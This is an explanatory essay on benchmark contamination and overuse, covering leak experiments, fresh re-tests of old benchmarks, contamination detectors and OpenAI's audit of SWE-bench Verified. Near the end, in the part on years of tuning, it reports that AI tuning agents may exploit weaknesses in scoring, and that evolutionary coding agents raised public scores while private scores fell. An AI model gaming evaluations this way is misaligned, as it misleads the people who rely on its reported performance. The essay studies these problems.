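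Part of the reason is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. If each step shrinks them by one part in 100,000, the direct contribution of an early training step falls to 37% of its original size after 100,000 steps and to under 1% after 500,000. Actual forgetting was faster. But complete forgetting required new text. When the model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage from the leak stopped shrinking before it reached zero. The model also retained questions best when their copies were spread evenly through training. Copies that a crawler collects from many websites could well be spread out this way, so the results for a single early leak may understate the effect of accidental leaks.

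*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the forgetting experiment and also found substantial forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies remained statistically significant after the same amount of further training. Oddly, the effect of four copies also remained significant, while the effects of 12 and 36 copies did not. The most likely reason is that the groups of questions differed in difficulty, which could also account for some of the effect at 144 copies.

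Later training can restore the advantage from leaked test questions that a model seems to have forgotten. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters another 25 billion tokens of pretraining. They put five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, into the first 2 billion tokens. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both kinds on legitimate practice questions, using either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones. After this training, the contaminated models scored 2 to 4 points higher than the clean ones in nearly every case.

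GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a gap of two points between two models is only about one standard error. The consistent results across models are therefore more convincing than any single result. After fine-tuning, the advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on two related benchmarks, GSM-Plus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign of real learning, but that is doubtful for GSM-Plus because it consists of altered GSM8K questions.

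Schaeffer and colleagues' results on fine-tuning are compatible with Kocyigit and Yildirim's, although they seem to conflict. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on MATH's practice problems improved predictions of the test solutions in models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test. It made no difference at ten copies, and above ten it made the predictions worse, because the models lost some of what they had memorised. Kocyigit and Yildirim used only five copies. They also compared contaminated models with clean ones, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before fine-tuning.

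### When the wording changes

Shuo Yang and colleagues' 2023 paper *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* reported that a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4's benchmark scores by training on reworded test questions. Later experiments measured how much of the effect of leaked questions depends on their original wording.

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, including 100 GSM8K test questions. They trained each model on the examples three times and repeated the procedure with four random starting points. Fine-tuning changed the models' scores on all questions, so they compared the leaked questions with 100 others kept out of training. Scores on the leaked questions rose 25 points more than scores on the others in the original wording, and 19 points more in paraphrases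 the models had never seen. About three quarters of the effect therefore remained after rewording, with a margin of error from half to slightly more than all of it.

The gain on the original wording ranged from 12.5 points for one model to 46 for another. Much of the 46-point gain came from avoiding a drop in score, because in one run fine-tuning lowered that model's score on the untouched questions by 34 points.

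In another of their experiments, the format of the leak determined whether it raised or lowered the score. They fine-tuned a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 100 questions from ARC, a multiple-choice science test, with all the options and a final line such as "Answer: A." Its score on those questions fell by 18 points, while its score on questions it had not been trained on rose by 4. The scoring program didn't show the model the list of options, but checked which option's text the model gave the highest probability. The model had learned to favour whichever option came first in the list, which was right only a quarter of the time.

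Opoku and Banahene then trained the model on the same questions followed by the text of the correct answer. Its score on them rose from 46% to 100%, while its score on questions left out of training rose from 40% to 45%, so the leak added 49 points. The leak added 51 points when they reworded the question but kept the options, and 24 when they reworded both.

In *soft contamination*, a model trains on questions that have the same logical core as the test questions but different names, settings or phrasing. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied this with three benchmarks, MuSR (long reasoning puzzles), ZebraLogic (logic grids) and MBPP (Python problems). They divided each benchmark in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on material from one half. Where a table cell has two scores,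 the first is for the half the model trained on and the second is for the other half.

| Fine-tuning material | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% / 87.3% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% |
| Equivalent questions | 85.8% / 86.2% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| Similar text, not equivalent | 68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, training on equivalent questions raised scores as much as training on exact copies, and scores rose as much on the unseen half of the test as on the seen half. On ZebraLogic, equivalent questions barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score to 28%. That comparison is less clear because about half of ZebraLogic was already in Olmo 3's training data. Text that resembled the test only in topic did not clearly raise scores on any of the three benchmarks.

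Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a dose closer to what they had found in Olmo 3's training data, about four equivalents of a given MBPP question per 10,000 examples. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with equivalents of 125 MuSR puzzles, four for each puzzle, and went through the data ten times. On the unseen puzzles, Olmo 3 scored 62.4%, compared with 51.0% after clean fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B scored 68.9% compared with 59.0%, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 74.7% compared with 63.3%. Four equivalents per puzzle is realistic, but the total is questionable, because 5% of the examples were MuSR puzzles and the search of Olmo 3's data had found none. Part of Olmo 3's gain also came from the clean version's score falling during training.

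It is debatable whether the gain on unseen puzzles counts as contamination. In the first set of experiments, Olmo 3 learned from worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and better teachers produced larger gains. Some of the improvement may therefore be ordinary learning. Spiesberger and colleagues call the improvement shallow because it did not carry over to a related benchmark of detective stories, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that benchmark to begin with. Training on questions equivalent to those in MBPP did raise the score on another benchmark, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%.

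Rewording the test questions eliminated the gain from training on them in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, but left most of it in Opoku and Banahene's. Both teams kept the numbers in the problems, so differences in the rewording probably don't explain the different results. Schaeffer and colleagues' models were much smaller and could do almost no mathematics, so perhaps they could only continue text whose wording matched their training data. A more capable model may match a paraphrase to the memorised answer by its meaning. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in when the questions entered training and how often the model saw each one, and nobody has varied the model's ability alone.

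### The effect of a single leak

A leak can lower a developer's score or raise it by dozens of points, whereas Hardin's herdsman gains about the same from every extra cow. Large gains require many copies of the test questions, or exposure late in training in a format that suits the scoring program. A developer who wants to cheat can arrange these conditions. One who carelessly crawls the questions might gain little or nothing, especially if a lot of training on clean data follows.

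Training on some of a benchmark's questions can also raise a model's score on the rest. After Olmo 3 had trained on half of MuSR, its score on the other half rose just as much, so removing the half it had trained on would not have made the comparison fair again. Hiding half of such a benchmark would not protect it from a developer who trains on the public half. In this respect, some benchmarks are more fragile than a pasture, where grazing at one end doesn't use up the grass at the other.

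The experimenters chose how much test material to put in the training data, so their results cannot show how often developers expose models to test questions or whether they mean to. The same text has the same effect on a model whether somebody added it deliberately or a crawler collected it. The experiments are therefore compatible both with a commons, in which most developers are a little careless, and with a few developers cheating. Suppose 20 developers compete on a benchmark. If careless filtering gives each of them one extra point, the average score rises by one point and the ranking stays the same. If 19 are honest and one gains 20 points by cheating, the average also rises by one point, but the cheater probably ranks first.

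## Old tests repeated with fresh questions

Experiments that deliberately leak test questions to a model show how leaks can affect it, but they don't measure how much leaks and tuning have inflated the scores of models already in use. To estimate that, researchers write a new test using the original test's method and compare the same models' scores on both.

A model can score lower on a new test for reasons other than overuse of the old one. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) divides the drop into three parts. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old test and 70% on the new one. If it would score 76% on other questions of the old kind, 4 points of the drop come from tuning or leaks. If its true rate on questions of the new kind is 71%, another 5 points come from a difference in difficulty. The last point is luck in the choice of new questions.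 Researchers see only the total of 10 points. They can calculate how much luck is likely to matter (about one point either way with 10,000 questions), but they need other evidence to separate the effect of tuning and leaks from that of difficulty.

### A second test set used once

Kaggle's contests largely avoid this problem. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants submit answers to the whole test without knowing which questions belong to which part. They see only their public scores during the contest, and the private scores decide the winner at the end. Because the split is random, neither part is systematically harder, so a gap between the two scores points to adaptive overfitting.

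*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, the average public score was within two points of the average private score, and the differences were centred on zero. Of the five contests with larger gaps, one had a split that wasn't properly random, three had a public or private part of about 200 questions or fewer, and one used brain recordings from only seven people.

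The best submissions should show the most overfitting, since contestants had tuned them the most. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public questions, the top tenth of submissions had public scores about one point too high. By comparison, an attacker making that many submissions on a yes/no test of the same size could have raised the score of random guesses to about 70%.

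These results count against the idea that heavy use alone ruins a test set. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable, but they also suggest using at least 10,000 test examples as protection, far more than many language-model benchmarks have. Kaggle's rules also help, because a contestant who fits the public questions too closely risks losing on the private ones. Developers on an ordinary leaderboard don't face a final test on private questions.

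*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of contests, also finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance. The scores matched less well in a much smaller contest for AI agents. According to *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), three entries that shared the top public score of 72.7% scored only 54.5% on hidden tasks, while another entry scored 45.5% on the public tasks and 63.6% on the hidden ones. The percentages suggest that each set had only 11 tasks, so an 18-point gap would be two tasks and could easily be luck.

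### ImageNet, ten years on

ImageNet, a collection of photographs that models sort into 1,000 categories, was one of the main benchmarks of the 2010s. Its makers had not kept a second random sample, so Recht and colleagues had to build one. They took 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers on the same platform to check them under the original instructions. They also built a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures.

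Scores were 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The newest models generally lost less than older ones, even though they had benefited from the most tuning, which is evidence against years of tuning as the cause of the drop. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new test for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

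A harder test explains this pattern well. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each classifier has a skill, each photograph has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every photograph becomes harder by the same amount, Φ⁻¹(score) falls by the same amount for every classifier. A fall of one third comes close to the ImageNet results at every level of skill:

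| Classifier | Old test | New test | Predicted if the photographs are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, the best on the old test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.4% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
| Fisher vectors, a method older than deep networks | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.7% |

Small choices in building a test can easily make this much difference. Recht and colleagues drew three versions of the new test from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed in how many workers had picked each photograph as an example of its category. Models scored 2 points higher than on the old test when the photographs were the ones workers picked most often, and 12 points lower on the version that best matched the old test. That 14-point gap is about as large as the range of scores among all the convolutional networks in the study that came after AlexNet.

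The reason the matched photographs were harder is still unclear. Workers picked them 73% of the time and the originals 71%, so by this measure the new ones should have been no harder. Recht and colleagues also could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

### A new school arithmetic test

Language models raised the further worry that the questions had leaked. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated GSM8K with new questions in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check the 1,205 problems in the new test, GSM1k, or about $150 per problem. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote a new one with a set number of steps, without help from a language model. A second person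 solved each draft, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. The team then matched the size of the answers to GSM8K's.

People found the two tests about equally hard. In 15 minutes, one group solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Another group of 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem among five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

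The table gives results for some of the models. The last column gives the drop when the prompt uses worked examples from outside GSM8K and a slightly different answer format.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
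| Xwin-Math-7B | 55.2% | 49.2% | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Weaker models mostly lost points and leading models mostly did not. This pattern alone is not very informative, because a slightly harder test would also produce it. In the skill model above, extra difficulty that lowers a 50% score to 38% lowers a 93% score only to 88%. Comparing models that did equally well on the old test is more informative. Xwin-Math-7B and Llama 2 70B both scored 55.2% on GSM8K, but on the new test Xwin lost 6 points and Llama less than one. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain that, although the difference between the two drops is a little under twice its standard error.

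The leading models may have had contaminated training data despite their small gaps, because a leak adds little to a strong model's score. For a model that can solve 93% of the problems unaided, a leak of one fifth of the test would add only 1.4 points, too little to detect reliably with tests of this length. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models had learned arithmetic so well that leaks didn't matter. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and it seems unlikely that Mistral filtered the data for that model alone.

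Leaks probably explain only part of the gaps in weaker models. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops on the new test, but Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Llemma, an open mathematics model, had hardly any gap, even though its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems or used GSM8K scores to choose which version to release.

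*Excess Separability* (2026) objects that the gaps could equally reflect imperfect matching or an unmeasured kind of difficulty. It proposes checking whether a classifier can use incidental features of the problems to tell the two tests apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the matching worked.

### Repetitions in 2026

Language models can now write the new questions themselves, which makes repetition much cheaper. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 turn each old problem into a small program that changes the numbers, names and wording and calculates the new answer. Doing this for all 1,319 GSM8K problems cost about $100. These variants test something narrower than GSM1k's new problems do. A model that has memorised a problem's general method can still solve its variants.

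Sixteen leading models from late 2025 answered both the old problems and the variants. AIME is an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems each year, and Beyond-AIME is a less widely used set of problems at least as hard.

| Benchmark | Old problems | Variants | Change in points | Models that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 | 10 of 16 |
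| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 | 16 of 16 |

Beyond-AIME serves as a control, because its scores should also have fallen if rewriting generally made hard problems harder. Scores on the older AIME set also fell twice as far as those on the newer one, as one would expect if its problems had circulated for longer. This held when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variants. Six auditors with doctorates in science or mathematics checked all the AIME and Beyond-AIME variants and accepted every one.

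Cheng and colleagues' study is the best recent evidence that familiarity inflates scores, but it covers few problems. Its margin of error for AIME 2024, 11.4 to 17.0 points, reflects differences between models and not the small number of problems. If new numbers had made four of the 30 problems much harder, each of the 16 models could have lost up to 13 points. In one failure they describe, a model solved a problem about a square grid, then wrongly reused part of the solution on a variant. It may have remembered the original, or the variant may require more thought. Cheng and colleagues suggest a better test that uses variants of both an old problem set and one published after every model's training data end. If familiarity inflates scores, they should drop only on the old set's variants.

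The AIME variants also changed the ranking more than the new ImageNet photographs did. GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points, twice the average loss. These changes would not have been visible on GSM8K, where every model does well.

*GSM-SEM* (2026) finds a similar pattern with age. Fourteen models scored lower on rewritten versions of popular arithmetic tests. Their scores fell by about 5% on problems from BIG-Bench Hard, which dates from 2022, and by a negligible amount on a less popular logic test from 2024. Scores did not fall on a test from November 2025. But the tests differed in difficulty and popularity as well as age.

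In programming, Lo and Lo's MaxxBench (2026) changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. A changed task may, for example, require lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reran the comparison between original and changed tasks and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be due to added difficulty, since the comparison has no control like Beyond-AIME.

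Comparing scores on two different benchmarks gives even weaker evidence of contamination. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on an older test, SWE-Bench Pro, and zero on DeepSWE, and suggested that the older test might be contaminated. But DeepSWE's tasks are much bigger. In the tasks that *SWE-Touch* (2026) used, the reference solution changed an average of 730 lines of code in DeepSWE and 361 in SWE-Bench Pro. A weak model could therefore solve some SWE-Bench Pro tasks without having seen the answers and still fail every task in DeepSWE.

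### Why years of tuning did so little harm

Researchers have offered several explanations for why reusing the ImageNet and Kaggle tests led to only mild overfitting, and more than one may be right. Developers were trying to build good classifiers rather than work out the test answers. They mostly reacted only to clear improvements, which works much like the Ladder. ImageNet also has 1,000 possible answers per photograph, which makes it harder to work out the right one from scores.

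Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, add that the models were similar. They checked how often two ImageNet models were both right or both wrong about the same photograph. If two models with error rates *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ made independent mistakes, this would happen with probability *μ*₁*μ*₂ + (1 − *μ*₁)(1 − *μ*₂), which averaged 62% over all pairs of 66 models. The actual average was 85%. The chance makeup of a test set tends to raise or lower the scores of similar models together, so picking the best of them inflates the score less.

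By the standard calculation, ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models, all to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, if developers fix the models in advance. Accounting for the similarity between models raises the number of models about fourfold. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity can also help when developers tune models in response to earlier test scores, but only if the models are similar enough.

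Recht and colleagues suggest a related reason, that standard practice produced only a narrow range of models. Developers trained them by similar methods on the same fixed training set and discarded any that didn't fit it well. Chen and colleagues also credit fixed training sets with keeping comparisons fairly robust. Most language-model benchmarks supply only the test, and developers choose their own training data.

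### Models trained on most of the web

These explanations concern tuning, and the factors they describe offer little protection against leaks. If the same leaked pages reach every developer, the models will get the same questions right, so similarity between models can be a symptom of leakage. Good intentions don't help much either, because a crawler can collect an answer key by accident. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, when prompted with a few questions at a time, continued by writing out 80.1% of GSM8K's test problems with their answers. The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base was 0.8%, so training on the web does not inevitably cause a leak on this scale.

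The old safeguards are weaker now, even against tuning. A year's AIME set has 30 problems and GPQA Diamond has 198, so chance affects scores much more than it did on ImageNet, and developers who pick the top-scoring version are more likely to pick a lucky one. Developers also increasingly leave the tuning to AI agents, which can try many more versions than a person can and may exploit any weakness in the scoring.

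*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) tested four systems that repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its public score, then rescored the results on private tests from the contest site AtCoder. Two of the four overfitted on at least 30% of their problems: the public score rose while the private one fell. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests while another lost 1,610. The four systems had only 30 runs among them, so that 30% may be just two or three problems per system, but the losses occurred without anyone trying to attack the test.

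## Audits of released models

Outsiders can't watch an AI company assemble its training data the way irrigators can walk along a canal and catch a neighbour taking water out of turn. If they suspect contamination, they have to look for traces in the finished model or in whatever text they can search. Accountable monitoring was one of the clearest differences between the successful and the failed commons in Cox and colleagues' review, so it matters a lot how reliable these audits are.

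### Searching for the test questions

The simplest way to audit a model is to search its training data for runs of words from the test questions. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) searched the public training data of the open model OLMo 2 for problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. A 15-word run from the middle of the problem turned up for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough (53%), and a 25-word run turned up for 77 of 219 (35%). Short runs can match unrelated text by chance, while long runs miss copies with small edits, so no length avoids both errors.

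A search for contamination can show that it is present but can't establish that it is absent, as *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) acknowledges about its own search.

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders sometimes search the web for benchmark questions instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked up 513 MMLU questions. They flagged the 13.8% for which the top five results contained the correct answer and at least 30% of the question's eight-word runs. This shows that many answers are easy to find, but not that a particular model trained on them. They also estimate that contamination adds three to five points to scores, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the flagged share and a fixed factor of 0.4, so it is closer to an assumption than a measurement.

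A canary string is a unique run of random characters that helps developers filter out test files. Outsiders can also use it to audit a model, by giving the model the first half of the string and checking whether it supplies the rest. A correct answer is almost never luck, since 16 missing hexadecimal characters allow about 18 billion billion possibilities. But it proves only that the model trained on something containing the string, which could be an article about canary strings.

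A wrong answer proves even less, because people copy questions to other websites without the string, and a model may not memorise a string it saw only a few times. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends that developers strictly respect canaries and that benchmark makers protect their files with passwords, but it gives no figures on how often either happens.

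### Testing for the published order

Benchmark makers usually publish their questions in one fixed order, which is often arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer that order, whereas a model that trained on it may find the questions more predictable in sequence. Yonatan Oren and colleagues turned this into a test in 2023. In a simple version:

1. The auditor calculates how probable the model finds the whole list in the published order.
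2. The auditor shuffles the list 99 times and repeats the calculation for each shuffle.
3. If the published order beats all 99 shuffles, the auditor flags the model. A clean model has only a 1 in 100 chance of producing this result.

If *s* of *m* shuffles are at least as probable as the published order, the chance of a result this extreme from a clean model is at most (1 + *s*)/(1 + *m*). An auditor who flags a model when this figure is below 5% will wrongly flag at most 5% of clean models, a guarantee that most other methods lack. Someone who tests each of ten clean models on ten benchmarks should still expect up to five false alarms.

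The guarantee fails if the order of the questions isn't arbitrary, for instance because the makers sorted them by difficulty. It also doesn't cover misses, and the test can easily miss a model that trained on the questions one at a time or in a different order, as happens when people quote single questions on the web. The test also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which many commercial services don't provide.

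### Asking a model to finish the question

Auditors who can only send prompts to a model often test it for memorised text. They give it the first part of a test question, let it continue, and compare the result with the real ending. Anand measured how often this method gives the wrong result on seven open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Anand compared the texts either by exact match or by ROUGE-L, a similarity score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. A ROUGE-L score of 0.75 or above flagged the question.

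Anand measured false alarms on the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen. When the models received 60% of each problem, the similarity score wrongly flagged 2.1% of the completions, and exact matching flagged none. At 80%, the rates rose to 13.1% and 8.6%. Exact matching still flagged 6.2% of the completions for the 2026 problems, which were published after all seven models were released. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and a model that sees 80% of the problem can guess that ending without having memorised it.

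Short endings cause false alarms on older benchmarks too. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came close to the real ending for 31.5% of problems with eight or fewer words left to complete, but only 5.5% of those with 25 or more. Anand predicted that stock phrases such as "Express your answer as a common fraction" would account for at least 30% of the flags, but they accounted for 21%. More often, the model could infer the ending from the rest of the problem.

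Anand therefore compared each model with models from other families. If all the models finish a problem correctly, its ending is probably easy to guess. The table shows the share of MATH-500 problems flagged when the models received the first 60% of each problem.

| Model | Exact ending | Similar ending | Similar ending that other families mostly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.8% | 22.6% | 11.4% |
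| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 4.4% | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3.0% | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 2.2% | 8.0% | 1.6% |

The two Qwen2.5 models stand out clearly. But this comparison can only find a model that has memorised more than its rivals, so it can miss contamination common to all of them. If the same leaked pages had reached every developer, all the models would complete the questions, and the auditor would dismiss the flags as endings that were easy to guess.

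The method also misses contamination. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the exact ending of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a further-trained version of that model, shows almost no sign of having memorised them. Further training may have preserved some of the benefit of memorisation while removing the ability to reproduce the text, though Anand notes that this is unproven.

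Masking single words can give even more misleading results. Reddy M and Karmakar hid either one word of each MMLU question or one of its wrong options, and asked six models to restore it. By this test, an average of 72.5% of the questions were contaminated, compared with 13.8% in their web search. Their chance baseline for the hidden word was close to zero, which assumes that a model that hasn't seen the question picks words at random. But anyone can fill the gap in "the largest ___ in the solar system", or work out the fourth option from "true, true", "true, false" and "false, true". They didn't use new questions to measure how often a model succeeds without having seen the text, so the 72.5% is weak evidence of memorisation.

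### Statistical detectors

More elaborate detectors combine weak signs of contamination from many questions. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three of these detectors on 25 models.

*LLM Dataset Inference* compares the model's confidence on the suspect questions with its confidence on similar questions that were definitely not in its training data. For auditors who have no such questions, *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* uses another language model to write substitutes. *CoDeC* shows the model one question from a benchmark before another. When the model has not been trained on the benchmark, this usually makes the second question more predictable. If it rarely does, the model was probably trained on the benchmark.

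Only 201 of 335 results were correct. The table gives two of the trials. The first used samples of 2,000 texts from large collections, some of which the Pythia models had trained on. The second tested three sizes of OLMo 2 on GSM8K, MMLU and DROP (a test of reading and arithmetic). Of these three benchmarks, OLMo 2 had trained only on the practice questions of GSM8K. The last row shows how a rule that always answers "not trained on" would have done.

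| Detector | Correct on Pythia | Correct on OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 |
| Always "not trained on" | 16 of 32 | 15 of 18 |

(The test set of GSM8K was too small for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, so it gave only 15 results on OLMo 2. The simple rule would have got 12 of those 15 right.)

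LLM Dataset Inference did well on Pythia because the texts the models had trained on and those they had not were samples of the same material. On OLMo 2 it flagged the practice questions of all three benchmarks, two of them wrongly. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that practice and test questions differ in difficulty or style, and that this difference caused the false positives. CoDeC flagged everything in the Pythia trial, including the texts the models had not trained on.

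This confusion matters for enforcement because developers are allowed to train on a benchmark's practice questions. Unless a detector can distinguish those from test questions, its results cannot show whether a developer cheated.

### Reasoning models

Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering are even harder to audit. Developers rarely publish the worked solutions they train these models on, so an auditor has only the questions and answers to test with. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on half the questions from six benchmarks and tried ten detectors. They measured how often a detector rated a leaked question as more suspicious than an unseen one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

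When the questions leaked early in training, the best detector at first scored 89%, and several others scored over 70%. After a later training stage that is now common for reasoning models, most of the useful detectors got worse and some fell nearly to chance, although the contaminated models still scored about seven points too high. When the questions leaked at the very end of training, almost all the detectors did about as well as guessing. The results for single benchmarks are noisy (half of an AIME set is only 15 problems), but the averages show the same pattern.

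Wang and colleagues found that models contaminated at the end of training also became more confident on unseen questions of the same kind. Most detectors compare seen and unseen questions, so a leak that affects both is hard to detect. In the experiments with deliberately leaked questions, Olmo 3 gained equally on both halves of MuSR, which would cause the same difficulty. Detection can also fail when nobody has tried to hide contamination, because some routine training weakens the signs of it.

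### The end of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known audit of a benchmark concerns SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair drawn from SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. Each SWE-bench task came from a real bug that programmers had reported and fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. A model received the bug report and the code from before the fix, and its change had to pass hidden tests. Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one. In August 2024 it released the 500 tasks that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this benchmark became standard in announcements of new models.

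By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. It had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. A second team rechecked every problem the engineers reported.

OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task did not mention. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests also checked for features missing from the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

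The 59.4% applies only to a set of tasks that OpenAI chose because a model had struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If a model could solve none of those 82 legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI also found signs that models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate later version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task, and Claude reproduced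 a programmer's comment word for word.

This is good evidence that models from all three companies had been trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI published examples without saying how many tasks each model had memorised. It reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had been trained on, but doesn't say by how much. The models could also have learned the repairs from the projects' public histories rather than the benchmark, so removing benchmark files from the training data would not have been enough to prevent this.

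OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

Bad questions and contamination are separate faults. An unfair test lowers the scores of models that have not memorized the answers, and does so from the day of release, however few people use it. Contamination raises scores and builds up with exposure. In SWE-bench Verified the two reinforced each other, because a model that had memorized the original repair could pass an unfair test that a capable model without that memory would fail, so the last few points on the leaderboard were the most likely to reflect memorization.

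Repairing a test fixes a badly written task but not one whose answer has leaked. In Ostrom's terms, bad questions are a failure of provision, and limiting the use of a benchmark does not fix them.

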